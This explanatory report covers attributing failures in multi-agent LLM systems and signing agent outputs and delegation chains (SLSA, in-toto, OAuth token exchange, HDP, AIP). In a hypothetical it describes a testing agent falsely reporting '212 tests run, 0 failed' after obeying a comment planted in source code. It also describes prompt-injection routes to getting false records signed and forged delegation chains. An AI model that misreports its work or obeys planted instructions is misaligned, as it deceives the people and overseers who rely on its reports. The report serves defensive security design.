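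The Magentic-One part is also so small that a single log changes accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. AgenTracer-8B found the right step in 12 of those logs (20.7%), and Claude Sonnet 4, the best off-the-shelf model, found it in 11 (19.0%). On the automatically assembled teams, Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly better than AgenTracer-8B at finding the step.

### Results from 2026 and whether they are comparable

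AgenTracer and Aegis first appeared in September 2025. Newer work often uses *Who&When Pro* (2026), a set of 12,326 failures made by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injecting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* keeps only the cases in which the error turns success into failure, so the labels don't depend on human judgement.

None of the methods in this table received the correct answer to the task.

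| Source and method | Test logs | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, AgenTracer-8B | Who&When, 58 from Magentic-One | 63.8% | 20.7% |
| Same | Who&When, 126 from automatically assembled teams | 63.7% | 37.3% |
| Guo and colleagues, BLADE | Who&When, 58 from Magentic-One | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Same | Who&When, 126 from automatically assembled teams | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Same | *Who&When Pro*, 811 from Magentic-One | 84.0% | 80.9% |
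| Chen and colleagues, full log with replay | 220 of their own | 60.6% | 27.6% |
| Kong and colleagues, trained model | 600 of their own | F1 of 76.5 | Not measured |
| Same | Who&When | F1 of 51.1 | Not measured |

Only the AgenTracer and BLADE rows for Who&When can reasonably be compared, and even they use different underlying models. BLADE runs on Jev, a model that returns probabilities over fixed options. When given the whole log without BLADE, Jev found the right step in 24.1% and 50.0% of cases in the two parts of Who&When, more than AgenTracer-8B in both. Most of BLADE's lead on the automatically assembled teams therefore seems to come from Jev. Guo and colleagues also adapted the seven competing methods to Jev, and one could no longer use tools to verify suspicions, so their ranking may understate some competitors' performance.

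Injected errors seem much easier to find than natural ones. BLADE identified the step in 80.9% of the injected Magentic-One failures but only 31.0% of the natural ones. Differences in run length may explain part of the gap, since accuracy on the injected failures fell to 56.1% in runs with more than seven agent steps. Injected errors may also stand out from the surrounding text. The 31.0% figure is probably the better guide to accuracy on real failures.

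Kong and colleagues' F1 scores can't be converted into accuracies. Some results on Who&When also use stricter scoring. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that the debugging toolkit AgentDebugX counts an answer as correct only if both the agent and the exact step are right.

### A missing entry and an edited log

Now suppose that neither company kept entry 1 of the release log. The remaining entries still show that the testing agent tested version 4.1 and wrote the report. But the coordinator may have asked for version 4.1 by mistake, or the testing agent may have misread a correct request. Replay can't show which happened, because someone would have to invent the missing request, and the version number they chose would determine the result. If the coordinator did ask for the wrong version, entry 1 is the decisive step, and a method that chooses among the remaining entries can't identify it.

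Benchmarks often have gaps of this kind. Who&When records what agents produced but not the prompts and context they received, and Chen and colleagues judge that this prevents developers from reliably attributing at least 21% of its failures. When they removed the inputs from their own complete logs, one method's accuracy at identifying the responsible step fell from 30% to 19%, and its accuracy at identifying the responsible agent fell from 66% to 56%.

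An edited log can be worse than an incomplete one because nothing looks wrong. Suppose the testing company changes "4.1" to "4.2" in entry 2 before handing over its log. The testing agent appears to have done its job, and a reader will blame the tests or the coordinator. The software company has its own copies of the request and the report, but entries 2 and 3 exist only in the testing company's log. Rerunning the tests might expose the edit, since nine failures on version 4.2 would not fit the recorded "0 failed". But the testing company could reply that its test results vary from day to day.

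A second copy makes such edits much easier to find. The Magentic-One logs in *Who&When Pro* originally included a progress ledger that also recorded the orchestrator's instructions. In 636 of 811 runs, the only message that differed from its ledger entry was the injected error, so a program could find the error by comparing the two copies. Guo and colleagues noticed this flaw and removed the ledger before testing any method. Like a stored hash, the second copy must be stored where the log's owner can't change it. A tamper-evident log would also reveal the edit if the protection was in place before the testing company made the edit.

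The testing company might instead change its copy of the request so that the coordinator appears to have asked for version 4.1. The two companies' logs would then contradict each other, and an outsider could not tell which was genuine unless the coordinator's runtime had signed the original request. Even with a signature, the auditor would have to find out whether testing version 4.2 would have stopped the release.

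## What a signed record of one output must contain

The signed record must contain the output and state which of the testing company's agents wrote it, when, and in answer to which request. If the signature covered only the words "212 tests run, 0 failed", an intruder could change the other details without invalidating it.

Records of this kind already exist for images. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for identifying AI agents, describes the C2PA manifest, a signed record embedded in a file. The manifest declares which model produced the content, what inputs it used and how the content was later edited. OpenAI puts one in the images DALL·E 3 generates. Agents' messages rarely have anything similar. *HDP* cites a 2025 index of thirty deployed agent systems, only one of which signed its requests, and a signed request is no evidence about the reply. Liu and Yu's prototype signs outputs,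 and its record contains most of the fields the release example needs.

### Fields and the deceptions they prevent

Suppose an intruder between the two companies can alter, delay, swap and repeat messages, but has no signing key. The record needs a hash of the report's exact bytes. Without it, the intruder could change "9 failed" to "0 failed" in the report only, and the signature on the record would still verify.

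The deployer's name matters when one key signs for several services, because the verifier's register lookup identifies only the key's owner. If the testing company used the same key for its paid service and for a free demonstration that returns sample results, a sample could pass as a real report. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for recording how software was built, guards against a similar confusion. It has consumers accept only specific pairs of signer and build platform, and it requires a separate platform identifier for each mode of operation that differs in security.

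Instance and system identifiers narrow the source to one agent within the company. The testing company may also run an agent that writes manuals, and a manual could contain "212 tests run, 0 failed" as an example of what the software prints. Without the identifiers, the intruder could present that agent's signed output as a test report.

If a key is stolen, the testing company withdraws it, and verifiers refuse records that carry its key identifier. A verifier that instead tried every key it had ever stored for the company could accept a forgery made with the stolen key. In Liu and Yu's design, the identifier is computed from the public key and sent outside the signed part of the record. The intruder can change the identifier but gains nothing, because it then no longer matches the register.

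A signed record needs creation and expiry times, because without them a report from last year would remain as valid as one from this morning. But the signer's clock supplies the creation time, so someone with a stolen key can backdate a forgery to before the theft. SLSA recommends signing methods that make key theft easier to detect, such as public logs of signatures or time-stamping services. Expiry also complicates audits. A customer who asks in March about a January report will find the record expired and will need separate evidence that it was valid when the coordinator accepted it.

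A nonce is a number that the signer uses only once. Suppose the tests pass at 10:00, a developer changes the program at 10:30, and a second run finds nine failures. An intruder blocks the second report and sends the first one again. The first report is unaltered and has not expired, but a verifier that stores earlier nonces will reject it. Liu and Yu use a random 128-bit number as the nonce. Their verifiers don't share stored nonces, so a second verifier could still accept the same report. The nonce also doesn't help if the intruder holds back the 10:00 report and first delivers it after the change, because no verifier has stored its nonce yet.

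The record needs a reference to the task so that the coordinator can detect a delayed report. The coordinator can put a fresh identifier in every request, and the testing company's runtime can copy that identifier into the record together with a hash of the request. Without a task reference, the intruder could also swap the answers to two simultaneous requests, one about version 4.1 and one about version 4.2, since neither answer mentions a version. The hash is needed to detect changes to the request itself. If the intruder changed "4.2" to "4.1" in the request on its way to the testing agent, the identifier would still match, but the hash would not.

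Many agents send long reports in pieces as the model generates them, so the record must also state its scope, meaning the stretch of output it covers. Otherwise, the intruder could drop a second piece that reads "The payment tests did not start", and the coordinator would mistake the signed fragment for the whole report. A signed scope label shows that the record covers only a fragment, but the record also needs a session identifier, a sequence number and a mark on the last piece to show which fragment it is and how many others exist. These fields also protect the order of separate messages. Suppose the testing agent reports "0 failed", somebody changes the program, and the agent then reports "9 failed". If the two messages were reversed, the change would appear to have repaired nine failures.

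The record also needs a field that states its type. The testing company's runtime may use the same key to sign receipts for files it receives and reports it releases. If the two kinds of record look alike, the intruder can send the company a file containing "212 tests run, 0 failed", get back a signed receipt, and present the receipt to the coordinator as a report.

### The finished record

The signature covers every row of this table except the last two.

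| Field | Value for the one-line report | In the prototype's record? |
|---|---|---|
| Type and version | Agent output, version 1 | It has a version |
| Output hash | SHA-256 hash of the report's 23 bytes | Yes |
| Deployer | The testing company's paid service | Yes |
| System and instance | The testing agent, and the copy of it that ran | Yes |
| Created | 14 January, 10:42 UTC | Yes |
| Expires | 14 January, 11:42 UTC | Yes |
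| Nonce | A random 128-bit number | Yes |
| Task reference | The request's identifier and the hash of its text | No field of its own |
| Scope | One complete message | Yes, as one of four labels |
| Session | Identifier of the exchange with the coordinator | No |
| Sequence | Piece 1, last piece | No |
| Key identifier | Computed from the testing company's public key | Yes |
| Signature | Made with the testing company's private key | Yes |

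Liu and Yu's record also contains a reference to the parent's record and fields for checking a whole delegation chain. The parent reference is the closest thing the record has to a task reference. A deployer could presumably add the request's hash as an optional attribute, but the verifier would then need an extra rule to check it.

The prototype's four scope labels stand for a session, a turn, a tool call and a fixed number of tokens (the word fragments that a model generates one by one). The record has no session identifiers, segment indices or tool-call identifiers, so a verifier can learn that it covers the output of a tool call but not which tool call. Liu and Yu acknowledge that a deployer must add such fields before claiming any protection against reordering or against moving a record between sessions. The missing fields didn't matter in their LangGraph tests, which signed one complete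 output per step. They also matter little for a one-line report that the testing agent sends in one piece, where the missing task reference is a more serious omission.

### The verifier's checks in order

The coordinator's runtime receives the report, the record and the signature. It already has a register of deployers' keys and a copy of its own request.

1. It reads the type and version, and rejects any format it doesn't know.
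2. It looks up the deployer in the register and confirms that the key identifier belongs to that deployer and that nobody has withdrawn the key.
3. It verifies the signature over the complete record, using the key from the register and never one that arrived with the report.
4. It checks that the current time lies between creation and expiry.
5. It hashes the bytes of the report as they arrived and compares the result with the hash in the record.
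6. It compares the task reference with its own request, the agent's identifiers with the agent it asked, and the scope and sequence with what it expected to receive.
7. It looks for the nonce in its memory. If the nonce is new, it stores the nonce and accepts the report.

Steps 2 to 5 and step 7 follow Liu and Yu's verifier. Step 6 borrows from SLSA's *Build*, a guide to verifying software, in which the consumer first checks that a record is authentic and belongs to the artefact, then compares its contents with what the consumer expected for the package. Someone installing software may have to research what to expect, for instance by finding out which source repository is official. The coordinator can form its expectations more easily because it wrote the request and can keep a copy.

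The verifier checks the signature early because, until that check passes, an intruder could have written any of the fields. Before then, it uses the deployer's name only to choose a key. It checks the nonce last for a similar reason. If it stored nonces before checking signatures, an intruder could copy the nonce from a genuine record and send it ahead in a record with an invalid signature, and the verifier would then reject the genuine record as a repeat. The verifier must also check and store the nonce in one atomic operation, or two copies of the same record that arrive together could both pass.

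An auditor who examines the record later should skip the check against the coordinator's stored nonces. The coordinator stored the record's nonce when it accepted the report, so a genuine record would fail the check.

### Who should hold the signing key

A language model can't reliably compute a signature, so a child can sign only by running commands that can read its key or by calling a tool that signs whatever it submits. Anyone who steers the child, for instance through an instruction planted in a file, can then get any record signed, including one with a false time and task reference. If the child's commands can read the key, the attacker can also copy it and sign without the child. A valid signature on an invented report therefore proves only that someone able to use the child's key signed those words. AIP, a protocol for agent identity, lets agents sign a hash of their final result.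 Liu and Yu don't count this as evidence from the deployer, because no signer separate from the agent observes the output.

A runtime that holds the key can hash the text it is about to release and fill in the other fields from its own records. In Liu and Yu's design, the agent supplies none of the signed fields. If the child invents its report, the signature still proves that the testing company's runtime released those words at about the stated time and in answer to this request. This is useful evidence of origin, provided the child cannot access the key or the program that writes the fields.

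Build platforms face the same danger, because they run their customers' build scripts close to the program that signs the records. SLSA grades their protection in levels. Level 1 requires a record, which may be unsigned and which the specification calls trivial to forge. Level 2 requires a hosted platform that signs the record. Level 3, the highest so far, requires the platform to keep the signing key out of the environment where the customer's scripts run. Even then, an attacker might get the trusted part of the platform to sign false information, so SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* has that part generate every field itself, with an optional exception for the output's hash. An agent's runtime doesn't need that exception, because it has the final text and can hash it. Many organisations apparently don't reach level 3. *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a set of conference slides, says that most teams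 who speak of SLSA mean level 2.

The separation matters more for the testing agent than for most agents because its job is to execute commands. If the runtime keeps its key in a file on the same machine, and the child's commands run under the runtime's user account, the child can read the key and sign with it.

A separate signing service prevents an intruder in the runtime from copying the key, but the intruder can still have false records signed until the company notices the break-in and cuts off the runtime's access. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) introduced a framework for protecting the steps of software production. It mentions an attacker who asks a hardware security module, a device that signs data without revealing its key, to sign a malicious copy of a package.

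When the child invents its report, the service's signature normally proves only that the runtime submitted a record of it. If every report passes through the service on the way out, the service can add its own evidence by computing the hash itself and setting the time by its own clock. If an outside company operates the service, the testing company can't backdate a report either. The service still can't tell whether the child ran any tests.

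For an agent that executes commands, it is probably best to have the runtime write the record and a separate service hold the key. Every signed report then requires a request to that service, and the company has one more system to keep running. A child that only summarises documents and has no tools can't read a key file, so keeping the key in the runtime may be good enough.

### A false report with a valid signature

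Suppose version 4.2 is broken, and a comment planted in its source code causes the testing agent to reply "212 tests run, 0 failed" without running anything. The runtime fills in the correct time, nonce and task reference, and signs the record. All seven checks pass at the receiving end, and every field in the record is accurate, even though the agent's reply is false.

A separate field for the number of tests would not help if the model supplied the number. A field is evidence of execution only if the runtime fills it from something it observed directly, such as the exit code of the test program. *AI Identity* makes the related point that provenance can't establish whether an agent acted as the person behind the task intended. Software provenance has the same limit. SLSA lists SpySheriff, a supposed anti-spyware program that was itself malicious, as a threat that the specification doesn't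 directly address. Even a perfect build record would not have exposed SpySheriff, because its makers built what they intended to build.

Torres-Arias and colleagues call false evidence of a step that produces only a result a "fake-check". An example is forged test results that trick others into releasing a product with failing tests. In their analysis, the attacker must either be the party responsible for that step or have its signing key. An attacker who plants a comment for a testing agent to read needs neither, because the comment can influence what the model writes, and an uncompromised runtime will then sign it. Fake-checks may therefore be much easier to carry out against agents than against conventional build systems.

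One of their defences against stolen keys is a threshold, which requires several parties to carry out the step and report the same result. The coordinator could likewise ask two testing companies and accept only matching results. It would have to compare the numbers of tests and failures rather than the hashes of the reports, since two models will seldom choose identical wording. The two agents would also have to fail independently, but both may obey the planted comment if they both read it. SLSA similarly warns about having several platforms rebuild the same software, because an attacker who finds a flaw in software shared by all the platforms can compromise every one of them.

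When the software company discovers the deception, the record at least shows which deployer released the report. Liu and Yu see this as a basis for targeted revocation, in which the coordinator stops accepting that deployer's key but keeps accepting the others. Whether that is fair to a testing company whose agent was tricked is for the two companies to settle in their contract.

### What carries over from software builds

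One guiding principle of SLSA, a specification for software supply-chain security, is to prefer attestations to inferences. SLSA therefore requires a signed statement about each program in addition to access controls. With access controls alone, people can infer that a released program is genuine only if the company's systems let programs reach customers solely through the official build. Such configurations are very hard to get right and keep right, partly because people keep getting added to access lists. Structural verification inside an agent system has the same weakness, because it also depends on a configuration that someone may later change.

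SLSA recommends in-toto's statement format. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a subject, which is one or more artefacts with their hashes, and a predicate, which contains claims about them. Two other fields identify the statement format and the kind of predicate. Verifiers match subjects by hash, regardless of file name or type, so a subject can be a one-line report as well as a program. SLSA's predicate describes how a build platform produced the subject, and most of its fields have an obvious counterpart in the release example.

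| Field | In a software build | For the testing agent's report |
|---|---|---|
| *subject* | Hash of the finished program | Hash of the report |
| *builder.id* | The build platform, including everything it relies on | The testing company's runtime |
| *externalParameters* | What the customer asked for, such as a source repository and branch | The coordinator's request |
| *resolvedDependencies* | The exact files that the build fetched | The copy of the program that the agent tested |
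| *invocationId* | One run of the build | One run of the child |
| *startedOn*, *finishedOn* | Start and end of the build | Start and end of the child's run |

SLSA's approach to external parameters is especially useful for agents. Because these values come from outside the platform, SLSA treats them as untrusted and requires the platform to record them and the consumer to check them. A runtime can likewise accurately record that somebody asked for a test of version 4.1 without checking whether that was the right request, and the coordinator can then use the record to detect a wrong request. The list of dependencies is less reliable, because even at level 3 the platform only has to make its best effort to complete it.

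A SLSA record has no nonce and no expiry time. Presenting an old record again is normal for software builds, since thousands of people may download the same program with the same record, possibly years after the build. But presenting an old test report again can be an attack, so an agent framework that adopted the SLSA format would be open to replay unless it added those fields.

Reproducible builds don't carry over well to language models either. With some programs, a second platform can repeat the build from the same inputs and get a bit-for-bit identical result, which corroborates the first platform's record. But a second run of a model will often produce different words even if it reaches the same conclusion.

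### Why a plan fixed in advance doesn't fit delegation

The original in-toto framework includes a second document, the layout. The project owner writes it before work starts and signs it. It lists the steps of production, the keys that may sign for each step, the expected commands, and rules about which files may pass from one step to the next. Whoever carries out a step signs a record of the command, the hashes of the input and output files, and by-products such as printed text and exit codes. The customer's software then verifies the layout's signature and expiry date, checks that every step has enough correctly signed records, and applies the file rules.

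This approach would suit the release example well if every release followed the same steps. The software company could write a layout with a build step and a test step, and require the test's input files to match the build's output files. If the testing agent used a folder that still held version 4.1, the hashes would differ and the release would fail verification, as long as the testing company's tools recorded the folder the tests actually used. In-toto has also been practical at scale, protecting more than 8,000 cloud deployments by 2019, according to Torres-Arias and colleagues.

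A coordinating agent often decides on the steps while it works. Suppose it finds that some tests need a database and hires a database agent from a third company. The layout has no step for this agent and no key for its company. The verification routine checks only the steps listed in the layout, so it would skip the database agent's record. If the coordinator replaced the testing company, verification would fail, because the test step would have no record with a permitted signature.

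The project owner can replace a layout with a newer one, but would then have to approve every unforeseen delegation while the agents wait. Giving the coordinator the owner's key would remove the delay, but also most of the protection. An attacker who steered the coordinator could have it sign a new layout authorizing anything the attacker wanted. Torres-Arias and colleagues say that stealing the owner's key gives an attacker arbitrary control of the supply chain. A layout constrains the parties that carry out the steps because someone else fixed it beforehand. Liu and Yu do without a layout because their deployers create delegations on demand.

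The two approaches can probably coexist. The software company could fix the outer steps of a release (build, test, publish) in a layout and let the testing company involve other agents within the test step. Each inner delegation would then need its own evidence that the parent approved it, because it was not approved in advance in a layout.

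## Linking records into a delegation chain

A signed record ties one report to the runtime that released it, but doesn't establish that anybody asked for the work. Suppose the testing company's agent passes the job to an agent run by a subcontractor. The subcontractor's agent returns "212 tests run, 0 failed", and the release later breaks. An investigator wants to know whether the software company ordered the test and whether the testing company hired the subcontractor. Each hand-over from a parent to a child is a delegation edge, and the edges from the first requester to the author of the report form the delegation chain.

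A2A, the usual protocol between companies, does not provide this chain. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, found that A2A does not expose the party that started a chain or the agents in between. The paper recommends carrying both in a signed token, such as one obtained through OAuth token exchange.

### What an OAuth token records about a chain

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access on somebody's behalf. An authorisation server issues a token that specifies what its holder may do, and the program attaches the token to its requests. In January 2020 the IETF, an internet standards body, published an extension called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693). It lets a program submit one token about a user and another about itself, and receive a new token that names both.

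The new token names the program now acting for the user in a field called *act*, short for actor. An *act* inside another *act* names an earlier actor. After two hand-overs in the release example, a signed token could contain this:

```
{
  "sub": "release-manager",
  "act": {
    "sub": "testing-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "coordinator" }
  }
}
```

The coordinator first acted for the release manager, and the testing agent does so now. Because the server signs the whole token, the testing agent can't remove the coordinator's name. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes this as a "cryptographically bound delegation trail". However, the standard calls earlier actors "informational only" and forbids recipients from using them in access decisions.

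That caution is sensible because the signature is the server's, not the agents'. *OAuth Actor Receipts*, a draft extension, notes that a recipient depends on the latest issuer to preserve the chain faithfully. If a chain crosses several companies, each company's server may simply copy the history it receives.

*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, posted to the IETF's OAuth mailing list in February 2026, describes how an attacker could exploit this. In one scenario, a release manager uses a build agent, which uses an agent that deploys test versions. Separately, an on-call engineer uses an incident agent, which uses an agent that can roll back the live system. A compromised build agent gives the server the release manager's token together with the rollback agent's credential. Both are genuine, so the server issues a valid token in which the rollback agent acts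 for the release manager.

The write-up leaves its author's name blank, acknowledges help from AI tools, and argues from the text of the standard rather than from an attack on a running server, so it is weak evidence about how many systems are exposed. One could object that the build agent did delegate here, since it held the token and chose to pass it on. But the token would look the same if the build agent had copied the rollback agent's credential from a log without the rollback agent's agreement. The optional *may_act* field helps because the release manager's token can use it to list who may act next, and the server can refuse anyone else.

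Even if all its records are accurate, a chain of this kind doesn't cover the testing agent's report, because the server issues the token before the agent starts work. The same token is valid whether the run ends in "0 failed" or "9 failed". The token is also sent with the request, not with the report that comes back. An investigator who has both the token and the report therefore has no evidence that the report came from the run the token authorized.

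Other proposals try to fix the chain itself. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note that the 2020 token exchange standard has no common rules for preserving, extending and validating a chain across exchanges. They define six profiles, which differ partly in how much of the chain a token discloses.

### Three ways to link signed records

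Liu and Yu start from the signed output records instead, and link each one after the first to its parent's record. Their paper is a preprint by two independent researchers, and they ran all the tests themselves. In the release example, the chain would have three records:

1. The software company's record *v*₀ covers the coordinator's request, "Test version 4.2".
2. The testing company's record *v*₁ covers its agent's request to the subcontractor.
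3. The subcontractor's record *v*₂ covers the report, "212 tests run, 0 failed".

The simplest construction is a signed linked list. Each record contains the hash of its parent's record:

prev_hash(*v*ₖ) = SHA-256(Canon(*v*ₖ₋₁))

Canon means writing the record in one fixed form, with the same field order and spacing every time, so that everyone hashes the same bytes. The child's runtime then signs its own record, including this hash. To check the chain, a verifier recomputes one hash and checks one signature per hop.

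The second construction replaces the parent's hash with a Merkle root, a single hash that covers the whole chain so far:

merkle_root = MerkleRoot(*v*₀, …, *v*ₖ)

A program computes a Merkle root by hashing every record, then hashing the results in pairs, and repeating the pairing until one hash remains. With four records, someone can prove that the third belongs to the set by supplying two other hashes, that of the fourth record and the combined hash of the first two. With a million records, about twenty hashes are enough. This lets someone check one distant ancestor without fetching the whole chain. An investigator who wants to see every hand-over needs all the records anyway and gains little from a Merkle root.

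The third construction is a directed acyclic graph, meaning a set of records joined by arrows that never form a loop. Here, an edge between two deployers needs both deployers' signatures. For a parent record *v*_A and a child record *v*_B:

*v̄*_B = *v*_B with its list of edge signatures left empty

*τ* = Canon(domain, SHA-256(Canon(*v*_A)), *v̄*_B)

*σ*_AB = (Sign(*sk*_A, *τ*), Sign(*sk*_B, *τ*))

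The text *τ* contains a hash of the parent's record and every field of the child's record except the signatures not yet added. Its domain is a fixed label that stops anyone from reusing the signatures in another protocol. Parent and child both sign *τ*, and the child then signs the finished record with its usual signature. An edge between two agents of the same deployer needs only that deployer's signature.

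Because *τ* includes the hash of the child's output, the parent can sign only after the child has written it. Unlike an OAuth token, the co-signature connects the parent's approval to one particular report. But the parent's runtime approves only the connection and is not required to check whether the report is true.

The parent must also be online at that moment. If it refuses to sign or takes too long, the delegation fails, and the child has no complete record to present.

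### Four forgeries with all keys secret

Liu and Yu consider four ways to falsify a chain without stealing a key. The forger may control the network, the agents and the documents that the investigator receives.

| Forgery | In the release example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Orphan | Someone adds an invented record in which the testing company tells the subcontractor to skip the payment tests | The testing company's signature is missing or invalid |
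| Splice | Someone removes the testing company's record, so that the software company seems to have hired the subcontractor directly | The subcontractor's record contains the hash of the missing record |
| Transplant | Someone attaches the subcontractor's genuine report on another customer's program | The report's record contains the hash of the other customer's request |
| Revised ancestor | After the release breaks, someone changes the original request from "version 4.1" to "version 4.2" | The testing company's record contains the hash of the original request |

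All three constructions expose all four forgeries. The last construction is particularly useful in a dispute, because even if the software company alters its request and signs the new version with its own key, the hash in the testing company's record won't match that version.

Signing each record separately without linking them would not expose the splice, because the two remaining records are both genuine. Liu and Yu report that separate signatures do catch the other three. This is a little surprising for the transplant, since a transplanted record is also genuine, but presumably the forger in their test had to change a signed field to make the record fit.

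Hashes and signatures also don't show whether a chain is complete. If someone presented only the last two records, the link between them would still be valid. Each record therefore includes its depth in the chain as a signed field, and the verifier rejects a chain if the number of records doesn't match the depth.

Liu and Yu treat a fifth problem separately. A parent agent meant to delegate to one child may end up with ten, each with a valid record. To prevent this, the parent's record has to state a signed limit on the number of children, and the verifier has to count the children it has already seen.

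### A stolen child key

The three constructions behave differently once a thief has a child's key. Suppose the testing company ran its own tests without the subcontractor. A thief with the subcontractor's key wants the investigator to believe that the testing company outsourced the work. The thief also has a copy of one of the testing company's signed records, which is not secret.

To forge a chain in the linked list, the thief writes a false report, creates a record for it containing the hash of the testing company's record, and signs the new record with the stolen key. The hash and signature are both correct, so the verifier accepts the chain, and the testing company appears to have hired a subcontractor it never dealt with. The Merkle variant fails in the same way because anyone, including the thief, can compute the new root.

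The hash proves that whoever made the child's record had seen the parent's record, but not that the parent authorized the child. In the co-signed graph, the verifier rejects the record because it finds no signature from the testing company on *τ*.

### What the theorem proves

Liu and Yu state this result as a game. A referee creates keys for the deployers and gives the attacker one child's key. The attacker may also collect signatures that the other deployers made on legitimate edges. The attacker wins by producing an edge between two deployers that the verifier accepts, even though the parent's key is still secret and the parent never signed that edge.

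The attacker has a negligible chance of winning against the co-signed graph, but wins with probability 1 against the linked list and the Merkle variant.

An accepted edge in the co-signed graph contains the parent's signature on *τ*. If the parent never signed *τ*, the attacker has either forged a signature or found two different texts with the same hash, and the theorem assumes that both are infeasible. In the other two constructions, the attacker needs only the stolen key and a public record. The result follows almost directly from requiring the second signature, and Liu and Yu don't claim any new cryptography.

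The protection has clear limits:

- A thief who has both the parent's and the child's keys can forge the edge between them.
- If the last few records in a chain all come from one deployer, a thief with that deployer's key can rewrite all of them. The deployer can do the same, since no other company's signature stands in the way.
- The theorem doesn't cover whether the parent's approval was wise or whether the verifier has heard that somebody withdrew a key.

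The game also counts an edge as a forgery only if the parent didn't sign it. Suppose the testing company has hired the subcontractor and is waiting for a report. A thief with the subcontractor's key could send a false report first and ask the company to co-sign it. If the company's runtime signs any response to an open request, the forgery succeeds without contradicting the theorem. Two signatures therefore protect a company against a false claim that it hired someone, but much less against an impostor who answers a real request.

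### Tests of the verifier

To test their code, Liu and Yu generated 27,000 falsified chains. Of these, 15,000 tested only the links between records, with 1,000 attempts for each combination of three constructions and five attacks. The other 12,000 also included the checks on each output record and left out the attack with too many children. The verifier accepted none of the 27,000 chains. A crash would have stopped the experiment, so no crash was counted as a rejection.

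This is good evidence that the program performs the checks it should on these attacks, but not evidence about SHA-256 or the signature scheme, since none of the falsified chains tried to break either. Liu and Yu wrote the list of attacks by hand, so a forgery they didn't think of would not be among the 27,000. They had earlier used language models to search for new attacks, but no longer count those results as evidence because the archive lacks the prompts and the code has since changed.

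### What the links cost

Checking only the links took 24.3 microseconds on average for the linked list, 72.7 for the Merkle variant and 499.2 for the co-signed graph. The abstract gives this range "per hop", but the body gives the same numbers for a whole chain at depth five. The body is probably right, since it describes the measurement in more detail. Even if the abstract were right, a five-hop chain in the co-signed graph would take only about 2.5 milliseconds.

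Two further experiments measured signing and full verification without a language model. In the first, three steps in LangGraph (a planner, a researcher and a writer) passed fixed texts along a linked list, with the writer under a second deployer. Over 1,000 runs, signing took 0.512 milliseconds per task and verification took 0.832. The second experiment ran the co-signed graph on three Amazon servers in separate data-centre zones. All 1,000 chains passed verification. Issuing the evidence took 3.651 milliseconds on average, and verifying it took 5.015. The verifier also rejected a replayed record, a parent missing from the register and a child whose key had been withdrawn. These times exclude encrypted connections and a separate key-management service, both of which a deployment between companies would probably use.

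In the most realistic experiment, a parent found the child through its A2A card and sent it a task. The child called a tool, and an actual model, Llama 3.1 running on the same computer, wrote the answer. Liu and Yu ran 30 tasks in each of three conditions, rotating the order. They also tried one controlled forgery, in which the attacker had only the child's key.

| Condition | Mean time | 95% of tasks finished within | Size of the evidence | Forged parent |
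|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 770.8 ms | 846.0 ms | None | Nothing to check |
| Linked list | 826.2 ms | 941.1 ms | 1,868 bytes | Accepted |
| Co-signed graph | 813.1 ms | 927.7 ms | 2,096 bytes | Rejected |

The linked list was 13.1 milliseconds slower than the co-signed graph, although it requires less work. The difference is probably ordinary variation between runs, since the model alone took an average of 681.3 milliseconds in the co-signed condition. Liu and Yu put the overhead of the co-signed graph at 42.3 milliseconds, or 5.5%, but the two parts they timed directly, issuing and verifying the evidence, add up to only 28.3 milliseconds. Thirty tasks per condition are too few to measure the overhead precisely, but they suggest that it is tens of milliseconds, which hardly matters for a child agent that works for several minutes.

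All three services also ran on one computer. If separate companies ran them, the co-signature would add at least one trip across the internet, and the parent's server would sometimes be down.

### One key for every hop in HDP

In *HDP*, when a release manager approves a release, an issuer creates a token with the manager's identity, a description of the approved task and a session number, and signs it. Every agent that later takes over part of the task adds a hop, a short entry with its name and a summary of what it intends to do. The signature on hop *n* covers everything before it:

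*s*ₙ = Sign(*sk*, [*s*_root, hop₁, …, hopₙ₋₁, hopₙ])

Here *s*_root is the signature on the original approval, and each earlier hop includes its own signature. Changing hop 2 therefore invalidates that hop and every later one.

In version 0.1, *sk* is always the issuer's key. A valid hop therefore proves that someone with the issuer's key recorded the hand-over, not that the named agent took part in it. If the issuer is the software company, its token can record that the testing agent hired the subcontractor even if neither signed anything. Signatures from individual agents are planned for version 0.2, but revision 03 of the specification submitted to the IETF, *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)*, still describes version 0.1.

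*HDP* emphasises that a verifier can check a token offline with only the issuer's public key, the session number and the time. Adding a hop, however, requires a signature made with the issuer's private key. Either the issuer has to be reachable at every hand-over, or the agents need access to that key, in which case any of them could forge the whole chain. *HDP* leaves stolen keys out of its threat model.

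The construction also seems unable to detect when the last hop has been removed. Each signature covers earlier hops but not later ones, and the token doesn't record how many hops it should have. If someone removes the last hop, the remaining token still passes every check that *HDP* lists, so the record of the subcontractor's part in the job could disappear.

*HDP*'s hops describe intended actions and contain no hash of the result. The protocol can help to show that a person authorised a release, at least to someone who trusts the issuer, but it cannot show that the release produced the output "212 tests run, 0 failed".

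### Permissions that narrow at each step in AIP

AIP, which lets an agent sign a hash of its result, is mainly a system for passing on permissions. As Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, describes it, a token is a chain of blocks to which each parent adds one. In the release example, it would grow like this:

1. The software company signs a block that allows testing and web searches, sets a budget of five dollars and permits at most three further hand-overs.
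2. The coordinator adds a block that names the testing agent, allows only testing and lowers the budget to one dollar.
3. The testing agent adds a block that names the subcontractor's agent and lowers the budget to fifty cents.
4. The subcontractor's agent may add a completion block with the hash of its report and the cost of the work.

A verifier rejects the token if any block permits more than the one before it. Other systems can easily omit this check. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) tested a chain of medical agents whose signed requests withstood impersonation, altered text and replay in all 100 attempts at each. But when the tester added the right to approve a reimbursement partway down the chain, that system's verifier accepted the addition because it checked who was in the chain but didn't compare each set of permissions with the previous one.

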